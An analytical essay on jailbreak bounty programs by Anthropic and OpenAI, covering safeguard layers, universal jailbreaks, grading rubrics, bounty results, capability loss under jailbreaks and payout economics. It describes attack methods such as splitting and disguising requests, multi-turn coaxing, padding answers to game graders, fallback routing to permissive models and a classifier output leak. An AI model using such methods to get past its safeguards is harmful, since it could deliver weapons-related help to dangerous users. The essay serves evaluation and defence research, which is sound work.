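# Jailbreak bounty programs as evidence of the misuse risk that remains in AI models

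## What a jailbreak bounty is and which part of the risk it tests

A jailbreak bounty is a program in which the developer of an AI model pays outsiders for ways around the model's safeguards, on terms set in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such programs, chiefly for questions about biological and chemical weapons. They do it partly to find and repair weaknesses before someone dangerous exploits them. The results also serve as evidence about residual risk, which is the risk of serious misuse that remains once the safeguards are in place. If practised attackers spend weeks on a model and find no way around its safeguards, the developer can cite that when it argues that little residual risk is left. The strength of this argument depends on what the attackers had to do, and on what else has to happen before a successful attack on a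 model harms people.

### The safeguards on a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. This lets the developer put several barriers, together called safeguards, between a user and harmful help.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, to teach it to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller systems that read the model's inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer kind that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes an answer and can stop the answer partway. The same document lists automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across many conversations, which can catch misuse that no single message would reveal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also vet users who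 want the most advanced capabilities and monitor account activity, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Because the classifiers are separate from the model, a user who persuades the model not to refuse has beaten one barrier and still faces the others. Anthropic made this point, SecurityWeek reported, when a researcher sent it examples of what they believed was a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Tests of "jailbreaks" can therefore measure different things. The jailbreak evaluation in OpenAI's system card runs the model without its full production safeguards, so it measures only refusal training, whereas the Anthropic bounties described below were designed to test classifiers.

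Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and the developer chooses which mistake to prefer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that annoys some users but catches more of the harmful cases. When Fable 5's cyber classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

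A model with open weights differs from a hosted model because anyone can download, run and modify its published parameters. The downloaded model retains its refusal training, though further training on new data (fine-tuning) can remove it. The classifiers, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers and don't cover downloaded copies. Every bounty discussed in this section tested a hosted model.

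### Why the prize goes to a universal jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input strategy that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. *Redeploying Fable 5* sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets a request through the safety margin but reaches nothing very dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behavior. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a domain, and bounties pay the most for this kind. To make universality testable, Anthropic's first bounty program counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

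The emphasis reflects what a person without expertise would need. Making a weapon takes many steps, and OpenAI builds its safeguards on the premise that severe harm requires a whole chain of them to succeed. A novice needs help with most of the steps, can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and may not know what to ask next. A trick that works for one question is of little use to a novice if the next question needs a new trick.

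An invented example shows how much a universal jailbreak can help. Suppose a project needs answers to 20 questions, and each message carries an independent 2 percent chance that the developer notices and closes the account. With a universal jailbreak that works every time, the person needs only 20 messages and has about a two in three chance of finishing. If each question needs its own jailbreak, which takes ten tries to find, the project takes 200 messages and the chance of finishing falls below 2 percent.

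Universality matters less when the attacker is a trained biologist stuck on one step, because a narrow jailbreak would supply the one answer needed. The people developers catch are not always novices. In September 2026 Anthropic published a misuse report with five case studies of work that could support the development of biological weapons. The individuals in them were "working scientists", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, though Anthropic could not say whether they intended harm. A good result from a bounty for universal jailbreaks is therefore much stronger evidence about the risk from novices than about the risk from trained scientists.

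### From software bugs to AI safeguards

Software companies have paid strangers for reports of security flaws since the 1990s. Netscape started an early program for its web browser in 1995, and firms such as HackerOne later built businesses running bounty programs for other companies. Companies pay because people will find flaws anyway, and a company is better off if the finder can sell the report legally.

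In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed extending bug bounties to AI. They recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties" to give people outside the companies a reason to look for harmful behavior in AI systems as well as security flaws in the code. Twitter tried a bounty for bias in its image-cropping algorithm in 2021. Anthropic ran an invitation-only program with HackerOne that paid for reports of safety problems in models already on the market.

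Bounties turned to jailbreaks as a class in August 2024, when Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack a safeguard system the company had not yet deployed. It asked specifically for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. Testing before deployment made the bounty more like a trial of the safeguard.

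The analogy with software is imperfect because a company can usually fix a coding flaw and check that the fix holds. Anthropic says that making any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it expects people to keep finding them and hopes that the serious ones will be rare and hard to find. A jailbreak bounty can at best give some idea of how hard a model's jailbreaks are to find, and can't certify that it has none.

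| Sponsor and program | Dates | Model in scope | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private bounty | Applications to 16 August 2024, testing later | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with prototype classifiers | Yes, early 2025 |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 3–10 February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers | Yes, February 2025 |
| Anthropic, second private bounty | To 18 May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with unreleased classifiers | None in the announcement |
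| Anthropic, standing program | From 22 May 2025, ongoing in March 2026 | Claude Opus 4 at first, then the latest and most advanced model | Summary claims at model launches |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent only | None on the program page |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | GPT-5 only | None on the program page |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Testing 28 April–27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 in the Codex Desktop app only | None on the program page |
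| OpenAI, standing program | From 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onward | None on the program page |

When its second private bounty ended, Anthropic (2025) moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4, which appears to be the standing program described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). OpenAI began a year after Anthropic with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), for a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users. It followed with its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* gives the testing dates for the latter. The July 2026 invitation from OpenAI (2026) made the series an "ongoing private program". OpenAI promised to tell researchers in the program about later changes of scope, so it is unclear from the public invitation whether the program now covers GPT-6 Astra,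 released in September 2026, as well as GPT-5.6.

The last column is the weakest. OpenAI's program pages describe the challenge but don't give its results. An invitation wouldn't normally include results, and a developer may report them in a model's safety documents. Participants can't disclose the results themselves, because both companies' private programs bind them with non-disclosure agreements.

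Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced a new jailbreak bounty between August and December 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, mentions "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" but gives no bounty result. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI raised its rewards for exceptional critical flaws and planned a security sprint with outside researchers. This appears to be part of its ordinary security bounty, which it runs separately from its biology bounty. Anthropic had opened a HackerOne channel in the summer for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

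### Four factors of the risk that remains

Suppose nobody wins a bounty. To see what this does to residual risk, it helps to write the risk as a product:

R = N × s × u × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of people who try in a year to get harmful help from the model, and s is the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards with the effort they are willing to make. The uplift, u, is how much the model's answers raise that person's chance of completing the harmful task compared with doing without the model, and c is the chance that somebody stops the person before they act. R is then the expected number of additional completed attacks a year, regardless of how many people each would hurt. If 1,000 people try, one in a hundred gets through, the answers add one percentage point to the chance of success, and the authorities or the developer stop half of them in time, then R is 0.05, or on average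 one extra attack every twenty years. These figures are also invented.

Developers care about s because R is proportional to it. If better safeguards cut s to a tenth and the other numbers stay the same, R also falls to a tenth, whatever those numbers are. This is a claim about relative risk, whereas calling the risk *low* requires some knowledge of all four numbers, and a bounty provides information only about s.

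The equation's use of averages can also mislead. People skilled enough to break safeguards may not be the ones who lack the knowledge a model would provide, and in that case multiplying the averages overstates the risk. Publishing a jailbreak raises the risk, because any number of unskilled users can then use what one skilled person found. Anthropic's draft framework for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks has a separate dimension for this, "discoverability", and gives the full score to any technique that is already public. A bounty tests only the finders, so what its results imply for everyone else depends on whether the finders keep their jailbreaks private.

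A bounty gives no information about N, the number of people who try, and other sources give little. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity for its September 2026 report and identified about 35 "distinct research efforts" of possible concern, but could not tell how many were legitimate science. The Irish Times mentions a University of Cambridge study of the Islamist armed group Boko Haram, whose militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. N is therefore above zero, but even a company that can read its own logs cannot estimate it well.

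Uplift is also separate from s. Anthropic's draft framework illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would be severe. If it did the same today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, there would be no capability gain. The baseline may move more slowly in biology, but the distinction still holds. A bounty entry is judged by how much of the model's knowledge it extracts, while other tests assess whether that knowledge would bring anyone closer to a weapon.

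Bounties barely test the last factor, c. Since GPT-5, OpenAI's rules have required that a winning attack not trigger moderation, and Anthropic lists testing its monitoring among the purposes of its standing program. Both concern detection during the conversation. But participants apply under their own names and have permission to attack, so they don't risk losing their accounts or being reported to the police. A real attacker faces both risks, and may give up or find ways around them. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a case from the September report in which Anthropic banned accounts connected with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The operator came back under new identities.

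A bounty measures even s incompletely. One reason is that an attacker can try several models and apps, while a bounty tests one model, and sometimes one app, as with GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop. In the chikungunya case, the platform the request came through had a fallback that sent prompts Claude rejected to other models with more permissive safeguards, so the person did not need a jailbreak. A bounty also tests the safeguards only as they stood during the test. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026, two months after the model's release, Anthropic loosened those safeguards so that about 85 percent fewer requests would fall back to a weaker model. The change was meant for people with ordinary health questions, and it may not have made the safeguards less robust, but no result from before that date could show this. Developers partly make up for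 the problem by replaying old attacks on new systems, as OpenAI did for Astra, and by automated search, which took OpenAI more than 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6.

A bounty's results are also limited by who entered the contest and how many hours they spent on it. The bounty measures success on a short, fixed list of questions, which has to represent everything an attacker might want to ask.

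## How a submission is tested and scored

The best-documented case is the private bounty that Anthropic ran in 2024. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the task, prints most of the grading instructions and reports the results. Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind two prototype classifiers, one that read the prompts and one that read the answers as the model wrote them. Anthropic had tuned the prototype to be strict, and it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the results below come from a stricter system than the ones Anthropic later released.

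### One submission, step by step

Every participant received the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, worded to reveal nothing dangerous. Anthropic also explained how the classifiers fitted together. Participants tried their ideas on the guarded model, and when one worked they filed a report through HackerOne with the model's answers. Anthropic asked for the message IDs and a plain-text version of any encoded answer. If a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic used the IDs to retrieve the exact exchange from its logs and graded it again.

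To establish what a full answer looks like, Anthropic put each question to a helpful-only model, a version of the model without refusal training, and collected five answers. A language model listed the main points of each answer, usually between 8 and 18, then merged the points that recurred in most of the five into a single rubric. The rubric leaves out most general knowledge and words that already appear in the question. Each remaining point counts once, however often an answer repeats it.

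The rubric score is the number of these points that the submitted answer contains. An answer passes if it scores at least half the average score of the helpful-only answers. This pass mark is lower than half the rubric, because the rubric pools five answers and a single helpful-only answer covers only about two thirds of it. If a rubric has 12 points and the helpful-only answers average 9, the pass mark is 5 (half of 9, rounded up), so an answer can pass while missing 7 points.

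HackerOne's staff used Claude to grade the answers. For most of the program, participants learned which of their ten answers had passed, though not the scores, and could resubmit once. Sharma and colleagues call this generous, since a novice with a real project has nobody to say which answers are good. That is fair for novices, but participants also learned from the feedback what the grader rewarded, which may help explain the kind of answer that did best.

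### What the 2024 bounty found

Anthropic received 113 reports and analyzed 85. Reviewers excluded 17 as not applicable, nine because they attacked the wrong subject area, and two because resubmissions had replaced them. No report got all ten questions answered with half the detail of a helpful-only answer, and nine got more than six. When Anthropic required full detail, no report got more than five, and the most any participant got across all their reports was six.

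The questions varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports got a passing answer to the hardest one, while more than 30 did for the easiest. Participants might well have found a universal jailbreak if all ten questions had been like the easiest, and the same safeguards would have looked nearly perfect if all ten had been like the hardest. Sharma and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered, but outsiders can't check whether a developer has done so if the list is secret, as it is in Anthropic's standing program.

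The same figures show that four reports passed even the hardest question, so each of the ten questions received at least one passing answer. A group that shared all its members' tricks would have passed all ten at half detail, although no single strategy did. Some of those passing answers were poor, for reasons discussed below, and a novice working alone would not have had the full collection of tricks. Still, "no universal jailbreak" describes only single strategies, and an organized group has no reason to limit itself to one.

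Anthropic's later tests also use a graded measure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on bounties with eight questions and the same half-score rule, and defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets more than five of the eight answered. Participants found 13 of these in a system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and four of the 13 got all eight questions answered. In the newest system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that got all eight questions answered. Under an all-or-nothing rule, that last test would have been a null result, a bounty that ends with no qualifying jailbreak.

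### OpenAI's rule and the attacks it leaves out

OpenAI awards the main prize in its bounties only for a single prompt that gets every question answered in a new conversation. The ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 bounties each had ten questions, and the GPT-5 prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept the rule but cut the list to five questions.

| Program | Questions | Pass mark for one answer | Full win | Credit for less |
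|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private bounty, 2024 | 10 | Half the average helpful-only score | All ten | Payment by number answered |
| Anthropic, tests published in 2026 | 8 | Half the helpful-only score | All eight | "High-risk" above five |
| Anthropic, standing program | Confidential set | Internal rubric for detail and accuracy | Universal and detailed, at Anthropic's discretion | Sliding scale |
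| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 10 | None in the invitation | One prompt, clean chat, no moderation | Second prize for several prompts, discretionary awards |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 5 | None in the invitation | One prompt, clean chat, no moderation | Discretionary awards |

Several attacks that would be useful to a real attacker don't win under this rule. Coaxing the model over a long conversation fails the clean-chat condition, and so does relying on what the model remembers from earlier. Using a different prompt for each question can get all the answers, but it isn't a universal jailbreak. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered a smaller prize to the first team that did this, but the GPT-5.5 invitation mentions no such prize. An attack that triggers moderation doesn't win either, which makes sense only if someone at OpenAI acts on the alert before the attacker has used the answers.

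Anthropic's 2024 rule was looser about method. Participants used gradual approaches over many messages, and at least one pieced together an answer from four separate prompts. But the bounty tested a chatbot on preset questions, so it provides little evidence about a model that plans and carries out a task over many steps. Participants could also be paid for answers with half the full detail, so they had little reason to keep working toward the rest. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

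A longer list of questions is also harder to clear. An attack that gets any given question answered 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, clears ten questions in one pass about 35 percent of the time and five questions about 59 percent of the time. If the questions are equally hard and the pass mark is the same, nobody clearing five questions is therefore slightly stronger evidence that the safeguards work than nobody clearing ten. But five questions cover less of what an attacker might need. OpenAI's invitations don't define what counts as an answer, so it is unclear which of the two companies sets the harder test.

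### How the grading errs

Most of the best-scoring reports in 2024 succeeded more by exploiting the grading rubric than by getting past the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues describe two methods. In one, participants rephrased a harmful question as a harmless one about a related subject, and the general answer happened to contain enough of the rubric's points. In the other, they asked for very long answers, which picked up points through volume. Long answers score well because the grader is instructed to count a point wherever it appears, even in irrelevant text, and deducts nothing for padding or mistakes.

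One of the ten questions was about a toxin. One submitted answer to it scored 8 out of 12 without mentioning the toxin or the plant it comes from, while a helpful-only model's answer scored 10. Another submission, assembled from four prompts, reached the pass mark of 5 although only two of the four answers contributed anything. Sharma and colleagues read both submissions and judged them much less useful to a would-be poisoner than the helpful-only answer. The judgment is plausible, but Anthropic made it about its own system and the paper supports it with examples. A blind regrading of all passing answers by outside experts would have been more convincing.

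Anthropic's automated evaluations end with a step that might have caught such answers, in which a language model checks whether the answer actually addresses the original question. The bounty left this step out, so its scores probably overstate how much harmful help participants got. That overstatement would make the absence of a universal jailbreak more reassuring.

Answers that wrongly fail are harder to spot than answers that wrongly pass, because nobody writes them up. The rubric consists of what the helpful-only model usually says, so a correct answer that takes an unusual route scores badly, and one that repeats the model's mistakes scores well. Every point counts the same, so an answer can fail for missing four minor points even if it contains the one detail that a trained chemist lacked. The grader may also fail to decode an encoded answer, so Anthropic asked participants for plain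 text.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had connected the classifier to the model. After the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful, participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Sharma and colleagues leave this report out of the successes because the classifier itself had worked. That is right for measuring how well the classifier recognizes harmful text, but less obviously right for measuring residual risk, since a malicious user would have received the extra words regardless of which component was at fault. An outsider who reads that a bounty ended without a universal jailbreak should want to know how the developer classified such cases.

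Anthropic also reran a random tenth of participants' prompts on versions of the model with and without each safeguard. Even the helpful-only model answered only about 16 percent of them at half detail. Sharma and colleagues think this was probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training lowered the figure to about 14 percent, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2 percent, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5 percent.

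### Jailbreaks that make the model worse

Disguising a question can also make the answer worse. The usual explanation is that a model has less capacity left for the problem when it also has to work out a hidden request and reply in disguise. The effect is hard to measure on weapons questions, because few people can judge the answers and publishing an answer key would be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke them. All the attacks they tried on models that refused mathematics got past the refusals, but accuracy dropped by up to 92 percent. The loss differed greatly between methods.

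Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's capability, using GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly when asked plainly. Under two attacks that split the request into pieces and disguise the reply, it scored 32.3 percent and 49 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. If attacks on strong safeguards always reduced capability this much, a developer could count the reduction as an additional safeguard.

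Newer evidence is a reason not to rely on it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, many of them from Anthropic's own bounties, on five Claude models using five sets of harmless biology and science questions. For each jailbreak, it used the best of ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, allowed its maximum amount of reasoning, lost 7.7 percent. The stronger models could decode disguised questions that the weaker ones could not.

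Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond and 12 percent on a biology set that mostly tests knowledge. In a preliminary experiment on a longer autonomous task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent. An attacker who needs facts therefore loses little by using a jailbreak, but one who wants the model to run a whole project may still lose a good deal. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages mostly describe attacks that would now fail. The most important exception is an automated attack that got past the deployed biology classifier on at least 92 percent of 25 harmful prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 percent. Zhu and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, conclude that developers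 shouldn't assume a meaningful loss when they argue that a model is safe.

The 2024 rubric records whether a point appears in the answer, so a jailbroken model can get credit for mentioning the right points even if it gets the values or reasoning wrong. Benchmarks with known answers reveal these errors, but only on harmless questions. The rubric in Anthropic's standing program covers accuracy as well as detail, though the company doesn't publish how it judges accuracy.

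### From answered questions to a finished project

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how likely someone is to finish a project from a score such as six questions out of ten. The person must complete every step of the project. A step succeeds 95 percent of the time if the AI model's answer is as detailed as a helpful-only model's answer, 50 percent of the time if it has half the detail, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. Based on the best participant's result, they assume a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40 percent chance of a half-detailed one.

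With ten steps, the chance that all ten answers are detailed is 0.6 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.6 percent. The chance of finishing the project is higher, because a half-detailed answer sometimes suffices. Each step succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and ten steps in a row succeed about 7 percent of the time. Without safeguards the figure is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60 percent. The safeguards have cut the chance of success to about an eighth. The reduction grows quickly with the number of steps, and for 50 steps Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of about 100,000-fold in their simulations.

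They call the model illustrative and list its weaknesses. They also argue that its inputs favor the attacker, since they come from the best of more than a hundred participants, who received feedback and could exploit an imperfect grader. The table below shows how much the result depends on the model's structure. The first two rows use their assumptions, and each of the others changes one assumption in the ten-step case.

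| Case | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, original assumptions | 60% | 7% | 8-fold |
| Fifty steps, original assumptions | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| The attack gives detailed answers at every step or at none | 60% | 36% | 1.7-fold |
| Only three steps need the model, the rest are certain | 86% | 46% | 1.9-fold |
| The person repeats each failed step once | 98% | 58% | 1.7-fold |
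| Other sources lift a half-detailed step from 50% to 80% | 60% | 31% | 1.9-fold |

(The second row multiplies average probabilities, which gives a smaller reduction than the median of simulated runs.)

The model's most important assumption is that steps are independent, meaning that an attack which worked on one step is no more likely to work on the next. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption by definition. The third row shows the extreme case, where an attack that works on one step works on all of them, and most of the protection disappears. So the model can't be used to argue that universal jailbreaks are unlikely. That premise comes from the bounty's result, and the model is used to calculate what follows for people whose attacks work only some of the time.

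The ten questions are clearly not equally difficult, since the number of reports ranged from four to more than 30. If some questions are inherently harder to get answered, a person whose project needs only the easy answers will get them, and a person who needs the hardest one may fail however often they ask. Real projects also include steps that anyone with a textbook can do, so the protection depends on the few steps for which the person needs the model. With three such steps, it cuts the chance of success by about half. With one, success falls only from 95 percent to 77 percent, which is close to the case of the trained biologist in the previous section.

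The last two rows concern help from elsewhere and second attempts. Sharma and colleagues concede that non-experts can probably recover from some errors by asking again. But that depends on noticing that a step has failed, and they worry about novices partly because novices can't tell. A person with good books, a knowledgeable friend or a second AI model can fill the gaps in a partly detailed answer, which weakens the safeguards. However, that person also needed the first model less, so it provided less uplift to begin with.

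## What the payouts reveal

If a reward for a universal jailbreak goes unclaimed for months, an observer might conclude that finding one costs more than the reward, but this inference depends on how the reward is structured and on conditions that jailbreak bounties mostly don't meet. If finding one cost less, the argument goes, somebody would have done it and collected the reward. Computer security researchers worked out this argument for software in the early 2000s.

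### How Anthropic and OpenAI pay

In its 2024 private bounty, Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report on a sliding scale, depending on how many of the ten questions the report got answered. The company paid out $95,000 in all, almost $3,000 of it to participants who filled in a survey about their hours. Sharma and colleagues don't publish the scale, but it can't have been proportional. Nine reports got at least seven passing answers each, and at a flat $1,500 per question those nine would have earned at least $94,500, which is more than Anthropic spent on all the reports together. Either incomplete attacks earned much less than a proportional share, or some of them earned nothing.

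A steep scale gives participants a reason to extend one working attack to more questions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic later made the scale steeper, raising the maximum reward from $25,000 to $35,000 and paying more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. They also describe a bonus that multiplies the reward by 1.05 for each answer that has at least 75 percent of the helpful-only model's detail.

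The bonus addresses a weakness of the 2024 rules, under which an answer passed at 50 percent detail and improving it further earned nothing. For an attack that has already earned $20,000, bringing one answer up to 75 percent adds $1,000, which would pay for 20 hours of work at $50 an hour. If the multipliers compound, a refinement that improves all eight answers at once adds about $9,500, or 190 hours of work. Improvements above 75 percent earn nothing more, so there is still no reward for matching the helpful-only model.

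Changing the pay scale also makes the results of different tests harder to compare. Participants found far fewer high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's newest system than in an older one, even per attempt. Better classifiers probably explain most of the drop. But the count includes attacks that get only six of the eight questions answered, and Anthropic had cut the pay for these before the newest test, so participants had less reason to finish and report them. The higher top reward would have had the opposite effect.

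OpenAI's main prize is for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question in the challenge. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first one, $10,000 for the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts, and smaller awards for partial wins at the company's discretion. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI doubled the main prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, although the GPT-5.5 bounty had only 18 days left. The July announcement doesn't reserve the prize for the first finder, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would pay for a second universal jailbreak that used a different method.

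| Program | Top reward | Pay for less than full success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private bounty, 2024 | $15,000 per report | Rises with the number of questions answered |
| Anthropic, private tests, 2025 | $25,000 | Rises with the number of questions answered |
| Anthropic, later private tests | $35,000, with a bonus for detailed answers | As before, but lower for narrow attacks |
| Anthropic, standing program, March 2026 | $35,000 per novel universal jailbreak | Sliding scale for detail and accuracy |
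| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | $25,000 to the first finder | $10,000 to the first team using several prompts, discretionary awards |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, before 9 July 2026 | $25,000 | Discretionary awards |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, from 9 July 2026 | $50,000 | Discretionary awards |

The two designs produce different evidence when nobody succeeds completely. Anthropic's payout scale gives participants a reason to report partial successes, so the company learns how close they came. A participant in OpenAI's program who gets three of five questions answered can't know whether a report will earn anything. OpenAI can see such attempts in its logs, but without a report it has no explanation of the method.

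### The argument from an unclaimed reward

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a product's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Cryptographers already thought about security this way. The security company RSA offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys of its encryption system, and Schechter thought the unclaimed rewards might have helped persuade the industry to adopt the system.

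Schechter argues that a company can estimate the cost to break its system by offering a fixed reward for every distinct flaw and repairing each one as reports come in. Anyone who expects to find a flaw for less than the reward can profit by looking, and earns more by reporting it than by selling it to a criminal who offers less. Once the reports stop, nobody believes they can find another flaw for less than the reward, so the cost to break the system must be at least that high. A successful claim gives an upper bound, because the finder was willing to sell the flaw at that price. In 2025, participants cleared all eight of Anthropic's questions with four different attacks on the older system. By Schechter's logic, a criminal could have bought any of these attacks for what Anthropic paid, at most $25,000.

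The company doesn't need to know the right price in advance. Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody claims it. A tester who holds back a flaw for a bigger reward risks losing the reward to a rival who reports it first. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) analyzes this scheme as an auction in which the reward grows over time and drops back to a minimum after each report. OpenAI's increase from $25,000 to $50,000 looks like one step in such a scheme, though the company didn't describe it that way.

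Ozment also argued that customers can safely use a product to protect information worth no more than the unclaimed reward, because a rational criminal would rather collect the reward than commit a crime that pays no better. He noted that the unclaimed amount only approximates the cost to break, since it also reflects transaction costs and risk. His rule works for thieves, who want money. Someone who wants a weapon isn't choosing between two sums of money, so a $50,000 reward gives them no reason to turn in a jailbreak, and the cost to break matters to them only as an expense.

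Schechter's argument requires a program that is open to everyone and accepts anonymous reports, so that even someone who bought a flaw on the black market could resell it to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their participants from applicants. An outsider with a working jailbreak can't simply claim a reward, so the lack of reports from people who weren't admitted is not evidence of what a jailbreak costs. Schechter also requires the company to pay for every distinct flaw. Anthropic's standing program does so for novel universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI's GPT-5 program promised its main prize only once.

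A developer that retrains its classifiers on a reported jailbreak can't be sure that it has stopped every variation. If some still work, the next jailbreak may cost much less to find than the reward, because the finder can start from the last one.

Testers also have to trust the company to pay. Schechter's fuller scheme, as Ozment describes it, uses an independent third party to check reports, so that the company can't falsely call a flaw a duplicate or play down its severity. HackerOne's staff did some of this checking in 2024, using Anthropic's rubrics. Under Anthropic's 2026 terms, the company decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information at its "sole criteria and discretion". A participant who sees a one in four chance of being refused payment would value a $35,000 reward at about $26,000.

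### When the work is worth it

The payouts do little to explain why people took part in 2024. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports that the attackers worked 4,720 hours in total. The $95,000 paid out therefore comes to about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 given the uncertainty in the estimate. A skilled security tester could earn more elsewhere. The average includes people who won nothing, and some participants may have expected to do better. Others presumably came for the challenge, to learn, or to have the program on their résumé.

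These other motives complicate the cost-to-break argument. Participants worked harder than the money alone would justify, which makes a failure to find a universal jailbreak stronger evidence that the safeguards work. But the rewards may have drawn few of the people who work only for market rates, and these may include some of the best attackers.

For someone who does care about the money, the decision is a simple bet. If an attack takes h hours, the person values an hour at w dollars, and the prize is V dollars, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of winning exceeds

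h × w / V

One universal jailbreak in Anthropic's 2025 tests took 100 hours to find. At $50 an hour, that is $5,000 of work, so a $25,000 prize justifies the work only if the chance of winning is above 20 percent. The table shows the minimum chance for other prizes and hourly rates.

| Value of an hour | $15,000 prize | $25,000 prize | $35,000 prize | $50,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 33% | 20% | 14% | 10% |
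| $100 | 67% | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| $200 | Never worth it | 80% | 57% | 40% |

A consultant who charges $200 an hour would give up $20,000 by spending 100 hours on a jailbreak, so even OpenAI's doubled prize would justify the time only if the consultant had at least a 40 percent chance of winning it. Few people could be that sure of beating a safeguard they have never attacked.

Low odds of success don't by themselves refute Schechter, because he counts failed attempts as part of the cost. If one attempt in five succeeds and each costs $5,000, a success costs $25,000 on average, which equals the prize. His conclusion fails when people misjudge their odds or dislike risking weeks of work. Ozment's safety rule assumes a criminal who is indifferent to risk, and few people who need a steady income are.

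Competition can also deter teams when only the first success pays. Suppose ten teams could each put in 100 hours at $50 an hour for an even chance of finding a jailbreak. If all ten try for a single $25,000 prize, somebody will almost certainly win it, but each team can expect only about $2,500 for $5,000 of work. If the teams knew how many others were competing, four could enter at an expected profit, with a 94 percent chance that at least one would succeed, while a fifth would lose money on average. In a confidential program, though, nobody knows how many others are trying. If every team assumes that it faces nine rivals, all of them stay out and the $25,000 goes unclaimed, even though any one of them could find a jailbreak at an average cost of $10,000.

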